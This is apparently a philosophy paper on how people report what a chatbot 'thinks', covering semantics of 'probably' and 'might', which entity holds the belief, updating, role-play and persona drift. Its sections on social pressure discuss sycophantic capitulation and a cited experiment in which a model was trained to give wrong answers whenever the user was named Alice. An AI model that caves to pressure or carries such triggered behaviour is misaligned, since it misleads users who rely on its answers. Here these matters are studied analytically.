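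Compatibility alone is too weak a condition for "might" reports. A chatbot that had never considered mice would not have ruled out a mouse in the wiring, but it would be strange to report that it thought a mouse might be responsible. Yalcin's probabilistic version also requires the believer's state to distinguish cases where the possibility holds from cases where it doesn't.

Some "might" sentences do not follow the clause. People hear "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease", one of Yalcin's examples, as a research finding. He explains that speakers here are trying to match what the relevant experts know, so "may" depends on the experts' knowledge. People ask chatbots many questions of this kind. If a chatbot answers that a drug may cause drowsiness, the report "The chatbot thinks that the drug may cause drowsiness" would normally attribute a belief about what the evidence shows.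 It would be a poor report if the chatbot had only failed to rule drowsiness out.

R1 also leaves out how much evidence supports the credence. Moss describes two people, Eric and Madeleine, who wonder whether Liem is wearing a green shirt today. Eric has seen Liem's shirt on 800 days, 500 of them green, and Madeleine has seen it on 8 days, 5 of them green. Both have a credence of 0.625. Eric can say that Liem is definitely likely to be wearing green, while Madeleine would do better to say that it might be probable. The chatbot's 0.6 could rest on records of thousands of similar breakdowns or on one line in a forum. R1 is true in both cases, so the neighbour cannot tell from it which evidence the 0.6 rests on.

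### Repeating the report elsewhere

The neighbour knows that the tank is empty, so she cannot say "It's probably the battery", but she can apparently say that the chatbot thinks so. Egan and colleagues use reports like hers to argue against contextualism. In their main example, a television reporter called Myles says of Professor Granger, "She might be in Prague." Granger is watching from a beach in the South Pacific. If someone asks her where Myles thinks she is, she can properly answer, "He thinks that I might be in Prague."

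This is awkward for a contextualist because the truth of a plain "might" sentence normally depends partly on what its speaker knows. Suppose that Jack forgets he has ten fingers whenever he eats pepperoni pizza, and Jill sees him finishing one. She cannot truly say "He might have eight fingers", even though Jack is alone and the fingers are his. If the same rule applied everywhere, Granger would be attributing to Myles a belief about what Granger knows, and she plainly isn't. Egan and colleagues argue that a contextualist who kept the rule everywhere would have to say that ordinary speakers are often wrong about what their own words mean.

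The contextualist can reply that the rule lapses inside a "that"-clause, where the modal shifts to the believer's information. Granger's report then comes out true, and so does R1 when the neighbour repeats it. But Egan and colleagues point out that the shift breaks an inference that looks valid. In the battery example, it would run:

The chatbot thinks it's probably the battery. What it thinks is true. So it's probably the battery.

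On this version of contextualism, the neighbour should accept both premises and reject the conclusion, because "probably" depends on the chatbot's information in the first premise and on her own in the conclusion. Relativism avoids this result because the chatbot's belief is false relative to the neighbour's information, so she should reject the second premise.

Egan and colleagues also complain that the exception for "that"-clauses is ad hoc, but their own examples weaken this complaint. In one, a military instructor in an office tells his troops to clear the foliage ahead of them if there might be snipers in the trees. He means if *the troops* can't rule snipers out. So whose information matters can shift outside belief reports as well, which makes the exception look less ad hoc. They acknowledge in a footnote that once a theory needs some constraints of this kind, others may be appropriate.

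Another difficulty is that the shift seems compulsory. The neighbour cannot use R1 to mean that the chatbot has a belief about how likely the battery is given *her* information, even if that information is prominent in the conversation. Words that merely depend on context usually allow more freedom. Silk, in *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal*, counts this among three objections that contextualists have underestimated, and develops a version of contextualism to answer them.

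All of these theories are meant to preserve the judgement that the neighbour's report is correct, and for R1 that matters more than which theory is right. Egan and colleagues treat it as compelling to infer from a speaker's sincere "It might be that S" that she believes it might be that S. The same inference with "probably" in place of "might" is the extra argument that Kripke's rule did not supply. On Yalcin's clause, the neighbour also reports the same thing as the user did, because the truth of R1 depends on the chatbot's credences whoever is speaking.

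### A test for context-sensitivity, and three answers

In *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore use reports to test whether a word is context-sensitive. They hold that a context-sensitive word typically can't be repeated in a report made in a different context. "I" is the clearest case. If Ophelia says "I love Hamlet", Guildenstern can't report this by saying "Ophelia thinks that I love Hamlet". They argue that "red", "every", "enough" and "ready" can be repeated in such reports, and conclude that these words are not context-sensitive. By the same reasoning, "probably" would not be context-sensitive either, and contextualism about it would be false.

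Leslie (2007), in *Moderately Sensitive Semantics*, trusts another of Cappelen and Lepore's tests more than the report test. If a sentence is context-sensitive, it should be possible to say truly that someone's use of it was false even though the sentence is true now. In Leslie's example, "A small picture hook is strong enough" is true now because the picture being hung is light, but it was false yesterday when a friend said it while hanging a 25-pound mirror. "Enough" therefore passes, as do "ready" and "tall", but "red" does not. Leslie explains why such words seem to fail the report test by comparing them with "nearby" and "local", which depend on context but behave in complicated ways in reports. If this explanation is right, the ease of repeating "probably" does not show that its meaning is fixed.

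But Leslie's preferred test gives the contextualist no positive support. The neighbour would have to say that the chatbot's "It's probably the battery" was true, even though it isn't probably the battery. This sounds wrong. In a similar case from Egan and colleagues, Watson is sitting with Holmes in Baker Street when he overhears Moriarty say that Holmes might have gone to Paris. Watson can tell Holmes that Moriarty thinks so, but it would be absurd for him to respond to Moriarty's remark with "That's right."

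In one example, Anne says "The apple is red" once while sorting apples by skin colour, and again while discarding apples whose flesh a fungus has stained red. Cappelen and Lepore hold that "Anne said that the apple is red" is true of both remarks because it reports a minimal meaning they share. Wieland (2010) disputes this in *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports*. Wieland imagines looking for an apple to eat in a dark kitchen, asking whether the one on the shelf is red, and hearing from Lepore that Anne said it was. The apple turns out to be one of the diseased ones, so Lepore has repeated Anne's words without conveying what she meant. Wieland concludes that people normally use reports to convey what the words meant in their original setting. On this view, a report can be blocked if "red" would be understood differently in the new setting.

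If a chatbot says "It's probably the battery", a neighbour can report "The chatbot thinks it's probably the battery" without changing the hedge, because "thinks" makes "probably" relative to the chatbot's information.

Suppose a healthy adult asks a chatbot about a dose of a painkiller, and it answers, "That dose is safe." Her brother later asks whether he can give the same dose to his small child, and she tells him, "The chatbot thinks that dose is safe." He will take this to mean safe for the child. Egan and colleagues find the same fault in telling someone who asks about Ophelia's dissertation that she "thinks she is ready", when she has said only that she is ready to teach a class. They allow that "says that" is often loose enough to repeat someone's words with a changed meaning, but find "believes that" much stricter. If a milkman says that a bottle is empty, meaning empty of milk, a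 chemist who cares about air might get away with reporting that he said it was empty, but not that he believes it is. "The chatbot said that dose is safe" is therefore a little easier to defend than "The chatbot thinks that dose is safe", though it could do the child just as much harm. Adding "for a healthy adult" corrects both reports.

In the third case, a user in Scotland asks whether she may camp on a moor, and the chatbot answers, "It is legal here." Her cousin in England cannot correctly report, "The chatbot thinks it is legal here," because his "here" refers to England, whichever belief verb he uses. He can correct the report by replacing "here" with "in Scotland." The chatbot's own "here" is also unusual, because it refers to the user's location rather than that of the computers.

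### Dropping the hedge

R2, "The model thinks it is the battery", leaves out "probably". If belief requires the battery to be at fault in every possibility that the chatbot leaves open, R2 is false, because the chatbot also leaves open the starter and the fuse. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argued in 2016 that belief is much weaker than this. *Believe is Strong but Subjective*, by Koev, Bill and Mohammadi, describes that view as saying that to believe something is typically to find it more likely than not and significantly more likely than any alternative. The chatbot gives the battery 0.6 and its nearest rival 0.3, so on this view R2 is plausibly true. R1 and R2 would then both be true, although the neighbour would probably hear R2 as the stronger report.

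One argument for the weak view concerns negation. "She doesn't think it's the starter" usually means that she thinks it isn't, whereas "She doesn't know it's the starter" does not mean that she knows it isn't. Hawthorne and his colleagues propose that only weak verbs behave like "think" here. Another argument is that speakers can follow a claim of belief with a stronger claim, as in "Scientists believe there is water on Mars. In fact, they know it." Hawthorne and his colleagues also point out that someone can say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" without contradicting herself.

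Koev and colleagues answer each point. They cite the linguist Laurence Horn's finding that some strong expressions allow the same shift of negation. Knowledge adds truth and evidence to belief, so it can be stronger without involving greater confidence. On their view, believing something means being fully certain of it, with a credence of 1, but this certainty is subjective and need not rest on good evidence. Being sure also requires evidence. So the person who believes it's raining but isn't sure is convinced that it is, but doesn't claim to have the evidence. On this view, R2 and R3 are both false of the chatbot, because 0.6 is well short of certainty.

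Part of their case for the strong view is that someone who believes one thing and believes another seems to believe both together. But two things can each be probable without being probable together. Suppose Jack spends three nights a week drunk at the pub, two sober at the pub and two drunk at home. On any given night he is probably at the pub (5/7) and probably drunk (5/7), but not probably drunk at the pub (3/7). Cases like this are a problem for the weak view. If the chatbot gave a third of its credence to each of the three faults, it would give 2/3 to each of "It isn't the battery", "It isn't the starter" and "It isn't the fuse". On the weak view, it would count as believing all three while being certain that one of them was false.

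The weak view also has trouble with a sentence like the ones Yalcin discusses. At 0.6, a weak theorist should be able to say both that the chatbot thinks it's the battery and that the chatbot thinks it might not be. Yet "The chatbot thinks that it's the battery and it might not be the battery" sounds contradictory. The strong view explains why, but it also implies that hardly anyone who admits she could be wrong about her car believes anything about it.

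Koev and colleagues tested the "believe but not sure" sentences experimentally. Participants found sentences with "I believe" in a present-tense main clause more natural than ones that combined features such as the third person, the past tense and embedding in a larger clause. Koev and colleagues argue that a difference in degree of confidence alone would not produce this variation. The result is relevant to R2 whichever theory is right, because R2 is in the third person. "I think it's the battery, but I'm not sure" is an ordinary thing to say, but if a user says "It thinks it's the battery", the neighbour may not infer that it isn't sure.

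If Dorr is right that belief reports vary with context, the degree of confidence that "thinks" requires may vary with it. R2 might be true in a casual chat but false in a conversation about whether to order a part, and the user rarely knows which standard her listener will apply. R1 avoids this problem because, on Yalcin's clause, "probably" itself sets the degree of confidence.

### Two uses of "I think"

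A chatbot might also answer, "I think it's the battery." People use "I think" in two ways, so this may or may not be the chatbot's report of its own belief. If the user has asked why the car won't start, "I think" softens a claim about the car, and a neighbour could sensibly reply, "No, it's out of fuel." If the user has asked for the chatbot's opinion, the answer may instead describe the chatbot, and an empty tank would not make it false.

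Koev and colleagues found that participants judged sentences such as "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" more natural when the question was about the rain than about the speaker's belief. Roberts compares modals with parenthetical uses of attitude reports. When nobody is asking about the speaker's state of mind, a response to either is normally about the world.

When "I think" only softens a claim, the reporter gets roughly what "probably" would give, a weakened claim about the battery. Despite the word "think", it is no better evidence than "probably" that the chatbot has beliefs. It may not even indicate doubt, because speakers who are completely convinced sometimes say "I think" to leave room for other opinions. A chatbot trained to be cautious might do the same.

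In the self-describing use, disquotation gives a different report. If the chatbot sincerely asserts "I think it's the battery" as a claim about itself, the direct report is that the chatbot thinks that it thinks it's the battery. To get from there to R2, the reporter has to assume that the chatbot is right about its own state. People usually assume this about each other. Whether a chatbot deserves the same trust depends on how its reports connect to its workings, which can't be determined from the grammar of "I think".

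### What a reporter may infer

The reports discussed so far stay close to the chatbot's words. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) argue in *Belief or consequences* that belief reports can be looser. On their proposal, someone can judge "a believes that p" to be true if they can infer p by hypothetically accepting something that a believes, with the help of their own beliefs if necessary. The proposition p itself need not be among a's beliefs.

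Their main example is Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7" follows from her two answers together. "Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5" can also be true. In that report, the judge accepts for the sake of argument that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and adds his own belief that 1 + 4 = 5. Mary would not put it that way, but the report is a natural description of her mistake.

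This proposal fits much of what people say about chatbots. Suppose the garage replaced the user's battery last March. She might tell the garage, "The chatbot thinks it's probably the part you fitted in March." The chatbot has no information about March, but the report follows from its belief and a fact that she and the garage both know. The proposal applies only if the chatbot has a belief, so it cannot show that the chatbot has one.

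The proposal does not turn R1 into R2 by itself, since nobody can infer that the cause is the battery merely from accepting that it probably is. But it can license a similar report when the reporter has information of her own. Suppose the chatbot believes that the cause is the battery, the starter or the fuse, and the neighbour has tested the starter and the fuse and found nothing wrong with them. If she accepts what the chatbot believes, she can infer that the cause is the battery. On the informal statement of the proposal, she could then report that the chatbot thinks it is the battery, even if its credence in the battery were 0.1. That would be a bad report of the chatbot's opinion. Tancredi and Sharvit restrict the kind of inference that counts, and a satisfactory restriction would have to exclude this one while still allowing the report about Mary. The neighbour can avoid the problem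 by saying that the chatbot narrowed it down to three causes and that she has ruled out two.

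## Whose belief is reported, and what a change of context does to the report

R1 attributes a belief to "the model" in the present tense, so it specifies a subject and a time. Suppose the user says on Monday that the model thinks it's probably the battery, and the neighbour repeats this on Tuesday. The neighbour is right only if whatever had the belief on Monday still exists on Tuesday and still has it. Nobody needs to check this for a mechanic, because she is a single person whose opinions usually last from one day to the next. With a chatbot, whether the neighbour is right depends on what "the model" refers to.

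### Four candidates for the subject

"The model" could refer to the trained weights, the numbers set in training and used in every conversation. It could refer to the deployed product, which adds a system prompt, tools and any stored memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that a product need not have a single set of weights, since GPT-5 could route one message to one internal model and the next to another. "The model" could also refer to the character, such as the default Assistant, or to the thread, the one conversation in which the user asked about the car.

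The weights are a poor subject for R1 because they are the same before and after the user's message and contain nothing about this user's car. They may well store the information that when a car won't start, the battery is often flat, so a report of that general belief might be true of them.

A product can have information that its weights lack. If Claude 4.6's system prompt led anything to believe that Trump was president, it was more plausibly the product than the weights. But a product also answers many drivers at once. If it tells one driver that the battery is at fault and another that the starter is, a report of the product's belief needs a qualification such as "in that conversation", which is some reason to attribute the belief to the thread instead.

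Philosophers call the choice between such candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards a chatbot's mental states as a useful fiction faces this problem, because they must still say what those states are attributed to.

### The case for threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of one conversation and has quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationism treats this condition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. "The chatbot quasi-believes that it's probably the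 battery" could therefore be true even if R1 is false.

Chalmers uses five criteria, which Beckmann and Butlin set out, to identify the subject of these states. The subject should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, persist through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and the quasi-beliefs that a theory attributes to it should be the ones it appears to have.

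The model as a mathematical function meets these criteria poorly. It is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular piece of hardware does little better, because one message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. A "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on one conversation wherever the computing happens, avoids both problems. But if the product switches models mid-conversation, one virtual instance ends and another begins.

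Chalmers wants the user's conversational partner to survive the switch, so he identifies the partner with the thread. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he defines a thread as a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. Chalmers compares this relation to memory, and he compares the thread to an online shopping cart, an example that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes. Amazon's computers around the world jointly maintain the cart, and a shopper can still add a book today and find it there tomorrow.

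The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also conclude that there is roughly one agent per conversation, but they start from interpretationism. As Beckmann and Butlin describe their view, the right subjects are those whose behaviour can be predicted well from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. No such set predicts everything a model outputs to everyone. Behaviour within one conversation is much easier to predict, because the system tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt adds.

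Shanahan describes dialogue agents as role-playing, sometimes as a distribution of characters rather than a single fixed one. After the message about the car, the text so far might suit a cautious adviser, who would say "It's probably the battery", or a brisk one, who would say "It's the battery". Sampling picks one of them. If that description is right, the answer partly determines which character is speaking. R1 could then be true of the character in the finished text, although no character had the belief before the text existed. A mechanic, by contrast, normally forms her opinion before she speaks, and the opinion explains what she says.

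Beckmann and Butlin think this picture makes characters too short-lived. Post-training concentrates the model's output around the Assistant, and they cite evidence that models settle into a few stable dispositional profiles, which they call personas. A persona has broadly coherent values and traits and can recur in different conversations. They keep the virtual instance view as a candidate, along with two views based on personas. The first identifies a mind with the stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active. The second identifies it with the machinery that produces a given persona in all of a model's conversations.

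### Objections to threads and quasi-beliefs

A common complaint is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism, another name for interpretationism, ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Chalmers accepts that his own notion applies very easily. On his account, a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has a quasi-belief about the size of an apartment if it has a map of the apartment. Since he never says that a quasi-belief is a mental state, the example does not refute him, but it does limit how far the notion can support R1. Congdon objects that ELIZA would have quasi-desires too, and that at some point philosophers have to decide whether a language model has the real thing. The user who tells her neighbour what the chatbot "thinks" is using the ordinary word, so defining a different word cannot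 make her report true.

Congdon's other main objection is that quasi-beliefs are unstable. A prompt to act as a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, and Congdon doubts that anything so easy to displace is a psychological state. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. He grants that a model will be too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but he thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs about others. On this view, whether a model has a quasi-belief depends on the subject, so the chatbot might have a stable quasi-belief that Paris is in France and none about the car.

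Jonathan Birch denies that there is any persisting subject. In passages quoted by *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he calls the sense of a continuing partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion", because each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. He imagines a British doctor who tells a patient that the next doctor will be the same person, because that doctor will have full transcripts. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that two doctors have different brains and different lives outside the notes, whereas each step of a chatbot conversation can use identical weights and all the earlier text. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against Birch, defending the possibility that the characters have minds of their own and are more than the user's projections.

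Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what passes from one step to the next. As a transformer processes each token, it stores vectors that later steps use through attention. In Llama 3 70B, an older and fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 per layer, in 80 layers, to each of 100 tokens). Some of the information carried forward resembles a plan. In one experiment, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line.

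The same mechanism gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer virtual instances to threads. When a conversation moves to another machine running the same model, the software usually recomputes the stored vectors from the transcript, and they come out almost exactly the same. A different model computes its own vectors, which may encode a different rhyme. Suppose one model answers "It's probably the battery" and the product sends the user's next message to a different model. The second model receives that answer as part of the transcript, but it need not have a credence of 0.6 that the battery is the problem. On Chalmers's view, the thread's belief may have changed, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's, a new subject has taken over that may never have held the first one's belief.

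### New evidence

The user now adds that the headlights are bright. A weak battery rarely leaves them bright, so suppose the chance of bright headlights is 0.1 if the battery is at fault and 0.9 if either of the others is. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the matching chance and divides each result by the sum of the products, so the new credences again add up to 1.

| Fault | Credence before | Chance of bright headlights | The two multiplied | Credence after (divided by 0.42) |
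|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Starter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Fuse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

R1 is now false of the thread, because the credence of 0.14 is below one half. "The model thinks it might be the battery" is still true, and would be false only if a faulty battery made bright headlights impossible. "The model thinks it's probably the starter" has become true. The past-tense report, "The model thought it was probably the battery", remains true because the credence was 0.6 at the time the report describes.

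The weights have not changed. They contributed the link between headlights and batteries both before and after the user mentioned the headlights. The product has changed only in this conversation, unless it saves the news to a memory that other conversations use. Whether the character has changed its mind depends on how many Assistants there are. If each conversation has its own, the Assistant has changed its mind along with the thread. If a single Assistant appears in all of them, it now thinks in this conversation that the car probably has a bad starter, but knows nothing about the car in the others. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a sharper case, in which two users credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. They suggest treating the conversations as branches of one mind, and they find contradictory beliefs in different branches no stranger than a person having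 different beliefs at different times.

A mechanic with the same starting credences would revise them in the same way. Her customer could say that she thought the problem was the battery and now thinks it's the starter, and both reports would be true of the same person. The first report went out of date when she learned something new, but it had not been wrong.

A chatbot that changes its answer can seem to be responding to evidence when its answers are only unstable. Suppose the user had written that the car is blue, and the chatbot had replied that the problem was probably the starter. The colour is equally likely whichever part has failed, so the credences should have stayed at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If dim headlights have a chance of 0.9 when the battery has failed and 0.1 with either of the other faults, a report of them should instead have raised the credence in the battery to about 0.93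 (0.54 ÷ 0.58). If the chatbot's credence in the battery falls to 0.14 when the user reports bright headlights, rises to 0.93 for dim ones and stays the same when the user mentions the car's colour, its first answer expressed a view that evidence could revise. If the colour changes the credence as much as the headlights do, "The model thought it was probably the battery" described at best a passing state, which would not count as a belief on an account such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, where beliefs must be stable. Listeners would draw the same conclusion about a mechanic who switched to the starter on hearing that the car was blue.

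Deleting the message about the headlights may bring back the answer about the battery. Chalmers's definition suggests that the thread has split, rather than that the model has shown more instability. The instance that answers after the deletion receives a history without the headlights, so it is not a successor of the instance that gave the starter as the cause. The view was revised only in the branch that included the headlights, and no instance lost that information. A user who sees only one chat on her screen will still naturally say that the chatbot has gone back to its old opinion.

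### A fresh thread

Suppose instead that the user starts a new thread, with no stored memory, and asks, "What did you think was wrong with my car?" Nothing else in the context window mentions the car. "It thought it was probably the battery" is true of the old thread but false of the new one. "It thinks it's probably the battery" is also false of the new thread, which never had an opinion about the car to change.

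The old thread is harder because nothing that could think is running while it sits unopened. But people have beliefs while they sleep, because of what they would say and do on waking. If the user reopened the old conversation, the software would rebuild almost the same internal states from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin use a similar idea when they say that a persona can count as active while a user is typing, because the model is poised to return to it. By that standard, R1 can remain true of the old thread for as long as the company keeps the transcript and the model.

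If the user types her original message into the new thread, she will often get the original answer. She may then report that the chatbot *still* thinks it's probably the battery. "Still" implies a subject that existed on both occasions, and neither thread did. The weights and the product did, but they retained only a tendency to give that answer to that message. A product with stored memory could also retain information about her particular car, such as a saved note that its battery is suspect.

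Chalmers compares threads with the workers in the television series *Severance*, who have one set of memories at the office and another at home. A report that such a worker believes something about her job may be true of her office self and false of her home self. On the view that a persona is one mind across conversations, a fresh thread is more like the same person waking with no memory of yesterday. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who loses her account and coaxes the same model back into the persona she had grown attached to. They think it natural to say that she has recovered it to some extent, but the recovered persona would have no memory of her car. Shared character is enough to carry over a tendency to blame batteries, but not a belief about one particular breakdown.

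### A different question or standard

Suppose a mechanic hears the answer and asks whether it is certain enough to justify ordering a new battery. The chatbot has received no new text and its credence in the battery is still 0.6, so R1 remains true in both tenses and for whichever subject it was true of before. The clause that Yalcin's semantics suggests for "probably" requires only a credence above one half, however much money depends on the answer.

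If the mechanic's question raises the standard for "thinks", as Dorr's view allows, R2, "The model thinks it is the battery", may become false. The past-tense report, "It thought it was the battery", would then be false too, because it would also require more confidence than 0.6. A reporter can therefore use the past-tense report to check whether the model's belief has changed or only the standard has. If new evidence has changed the belief, only the present-tense report becomes false, whereas a higher standard alone makes both false, although the user said nothing false while the standard was lower.

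The user can also put the new question to the chatbot. Asked "What should I check first?", it may answer "the fuse", because a fuse takes a minute to check. That doesn't conflict with R1. The fuse can be the best thing to check first even at a credence of 0.1, so a neighbour who heard only the second answer would be wrong to report that the chatbot no longer favoured the battery as the cause. Likewise, a thread with a credence of 0.6 in the battery ought to output "I can't be certain it's the battery" when asked about certainty.

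### An instruction to play a role

Now the user writes, "Answer as a garage owner who blames the starter for everything", and the chatbot replies, "It's the starter, no question." The garage owner thinks it's the starter, in the way fictional characters think things. He never thought it was the battery, so the past-tense report is false of him, though it is still true of the Assistant. The weights haven't changed, and the product has changed only in this conversation.

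If the Assistant is playing the garage owner as an actor would, it still thinks it's probably the battery, and R1 stays true of it in the present tense, since nobody would report an actor's lines as her own opinions. Shanahan's account leaves less room for this answer because the Assistant is itself a role. While the model produces the garage owner's lines, there need not be anyone behind them who has a view about batteries. On Mallory's make-believe account, the user has started a new game with the same prop, and what is true in the new game doesn't make the contents of the old one false.

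Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas, and the evidence they cite suggests that the comparison with an actor often holds. Models that play historical figures such as Charles Darwin on request keep their internal representations of what is true largely intact. An Assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed much further into the part stops refusing. A user can try a similar test by writing, "Stop the act. What do you think is wrong with the car?" If the model goes back to blaming the battery, it may have kept that belief throughout the performance, or it may just produce whichever character the latest message asks for.

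Characters can also change without any such instruction. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a long conversation about a model's own experience gradually moved it from the Assistant towards a persona that claims to be conscious. In a preliminary follow-up on Qwen 3 32B, they kept that transcript the same and altered only some of the stored vectors at the Assistant's earlier turns. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original vectors and a language model with the altered ones. This suggests that a thread's text does not determine which character is speaking.

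If each persona is a separate mind, a change of this kind ends one mind and begins another. "It no longer thinks it's the battery" would then be the wrong report, because the new mind never thought so. Beckmann and Butlin admit that, awkwardly, the new mind would begin with access to the old one's states. They compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people count him as one man whose character changed.

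A role that a developer writes into the system prompt is part of the product. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes an early example, in which developers made confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of one assistant with small changes to the prompt. The hedge in "It's probably the battery" could likewise come from the character's manner, so a reporter who inferred a credence from it could be wrong.

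### Social pressure

In the last case the user replies, "No, it isn't. Think again", and the chatbot answers, "You're right, it's probably the starter." Her reply could be evidence if she is a mechanic or has just tested the battery, because she would then be more likely to object when the battery is sound. But if she would have objected whatever the fault was, her message is equally likely under all three faults, so Bayes' rule leaves the credences at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new answer can't be a rational revision.

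The latest answer might be a concession in words only. A mechanic who tells a difficult customer, "Fine, it's the starter", may still test the battery once the customer has left. If the thread is doing the same, R1 remains true of it in both tenses and its latest answer is insincere. Or the pressure may have changed the thread's view without giving it a reason, as happens to people too. The past-tense report would then be true and the present-tense one false, as after the news about the headlights, but the new view would be no better informed. It's also possible that the thread had no lasting view, and was responding first to the user's message and then to the user's displeasure.

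*Tools, agents and sycophantic things* recommends looking at sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, both as the behaviour of an agent and as the product of a mechanism. The first two readings treat the thread as an agent that gave way. The third attributes the answer to training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a clear case of this kind, in which researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. According to the paper, the model is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Training that rewards agreement could produce a similar response when the user says "Think again".

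The weights are the same under all three readings, but here it is useful to report on them. If the model gives way to most users who object, whatever the subject, that is a lasting fact about the weights or the product, and experimenters can measure how often it happens. This tendency would also weaken R1 from the start, because the neighbour would be hearing about an opinion that one contrary message could have reversed, whereas she would expect a mechanic to stand by a diagnosis when a customer disagreed.

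## Accounts that find belief in behaviour, interpretation or conversation

A mechanic who thinks the battery is at fault says so, brings jump leads, tells a colleague which part to order, and is surprised if a new battery makes no difference. On some theories, a pattern like this is all there is to having the belief. Such theories could support R1 without assuming that the chatbot's words were sincere, the assumption that made the argument from assertion circular. But they require a much wider pattern of behaviour from the chatbot than one sentence.

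### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates it with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what her sentences mean and what she believes at the same time. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. Dennett put more weight on prediction. He wrote in 1981 that if people can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

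Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on an interpretationist view even very simple creatures could have beliefs, and that the view doesn't require consciousness. They turn to it because of a puzzle about names. Perhaps a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, but it can also coin a name for something that no earlier text mentions, and that name can't have inherited its reference from a human author. An interpretationist can explain the name in the ordinary way, by saying that the model has beliefs about the thing and intends to refer to it.

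Beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires. Frankish (2024) notes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. They ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer. So an interpreter who credits the chatbot with thinking that the problem is probably the battery must also credit it with a goal, such as helping the user find the fault. When there is only one answer to explain, neither attribution adds much. Someone who knew only that the model tends to output "battery" after messages about cars that won't start could have predicted the answer just as well.

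The attribution becomes more useful when there is more behaviour to explain. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and keep a written record of events and plans. One such agent is a simulated character whose goal is to throw a party and who spends the day talking to other characters. Little besides that goal would connect the conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape. Similarly, if the chatbot could act for the user, it might cancel a tow truck, ask a neighbour for jump leads, and get the garage to keep a battery in stock. R1 would then help to explain all of these actions and to predict what the chatbot would do next.

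Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a definition that fits this case. On this definition, a system believes that p if it tends to do things that would get it what it wants if p and its other beliefs were true. Cancelling the tow truck and borrowing jump leads would get the car started if the battery were flat, but not if the starter had failed. A model that stores the information that p but lacks this tendency does not believe that p, on this definition. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model's internal states could meet the main philosophical requirements for representing the world even if its behaviour were too disorganised for it to have beliefs.

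Some of the disorganisation may come from looking at too many conversations at once, as Goldstein points out in an exchange on the blog pauldfr. Goldstein and Lederman count roughly one agent per conversation. If ten threads contain ten different diagnoses of ten cars, the threads may each be orderly. On this view, R1 is true of the user's thread if crediting that thread with the belief is part of the best explanation of what it does, whatever happens in the others.

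### When several interpretations fit

An interpreter can often fit different beliefs to the same behaviour by changing the desires that go with them. Suppose one interpreter gives the chatbot a credence of 0.6 that the battery is the cause and a desire to be candid. Another gives it a credence of 0.95 and a desire to avoid sounding too sure, perhaps because its developers rewarded caution. Both interpretations can explain why it said "It's probably the battery". R1 is true on either one, since both credences are above one half. R2 is much more plausible on the second, although it would still be false if belief required complete certainty.

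Other rival interpretations also cast doubt on R1. Suppose the chatbot decides what to check by multiplying its credence in each fault by the value it places on finding that fault. On the even-handed interpretation in the table, it values finding all three faults equally. On the biased interpretation, it thinks the faults are equally likely but most values finding battery faults.

| Fault | Even-handed: credence × value | Biased: credence × value | Result on both |
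|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.6 × 1 | 1/3 × 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Starter | 0.3 × 1 | 1/3 × 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fuse | 0.1 × 1 | 1/3 × 0.3 | 0.1 |

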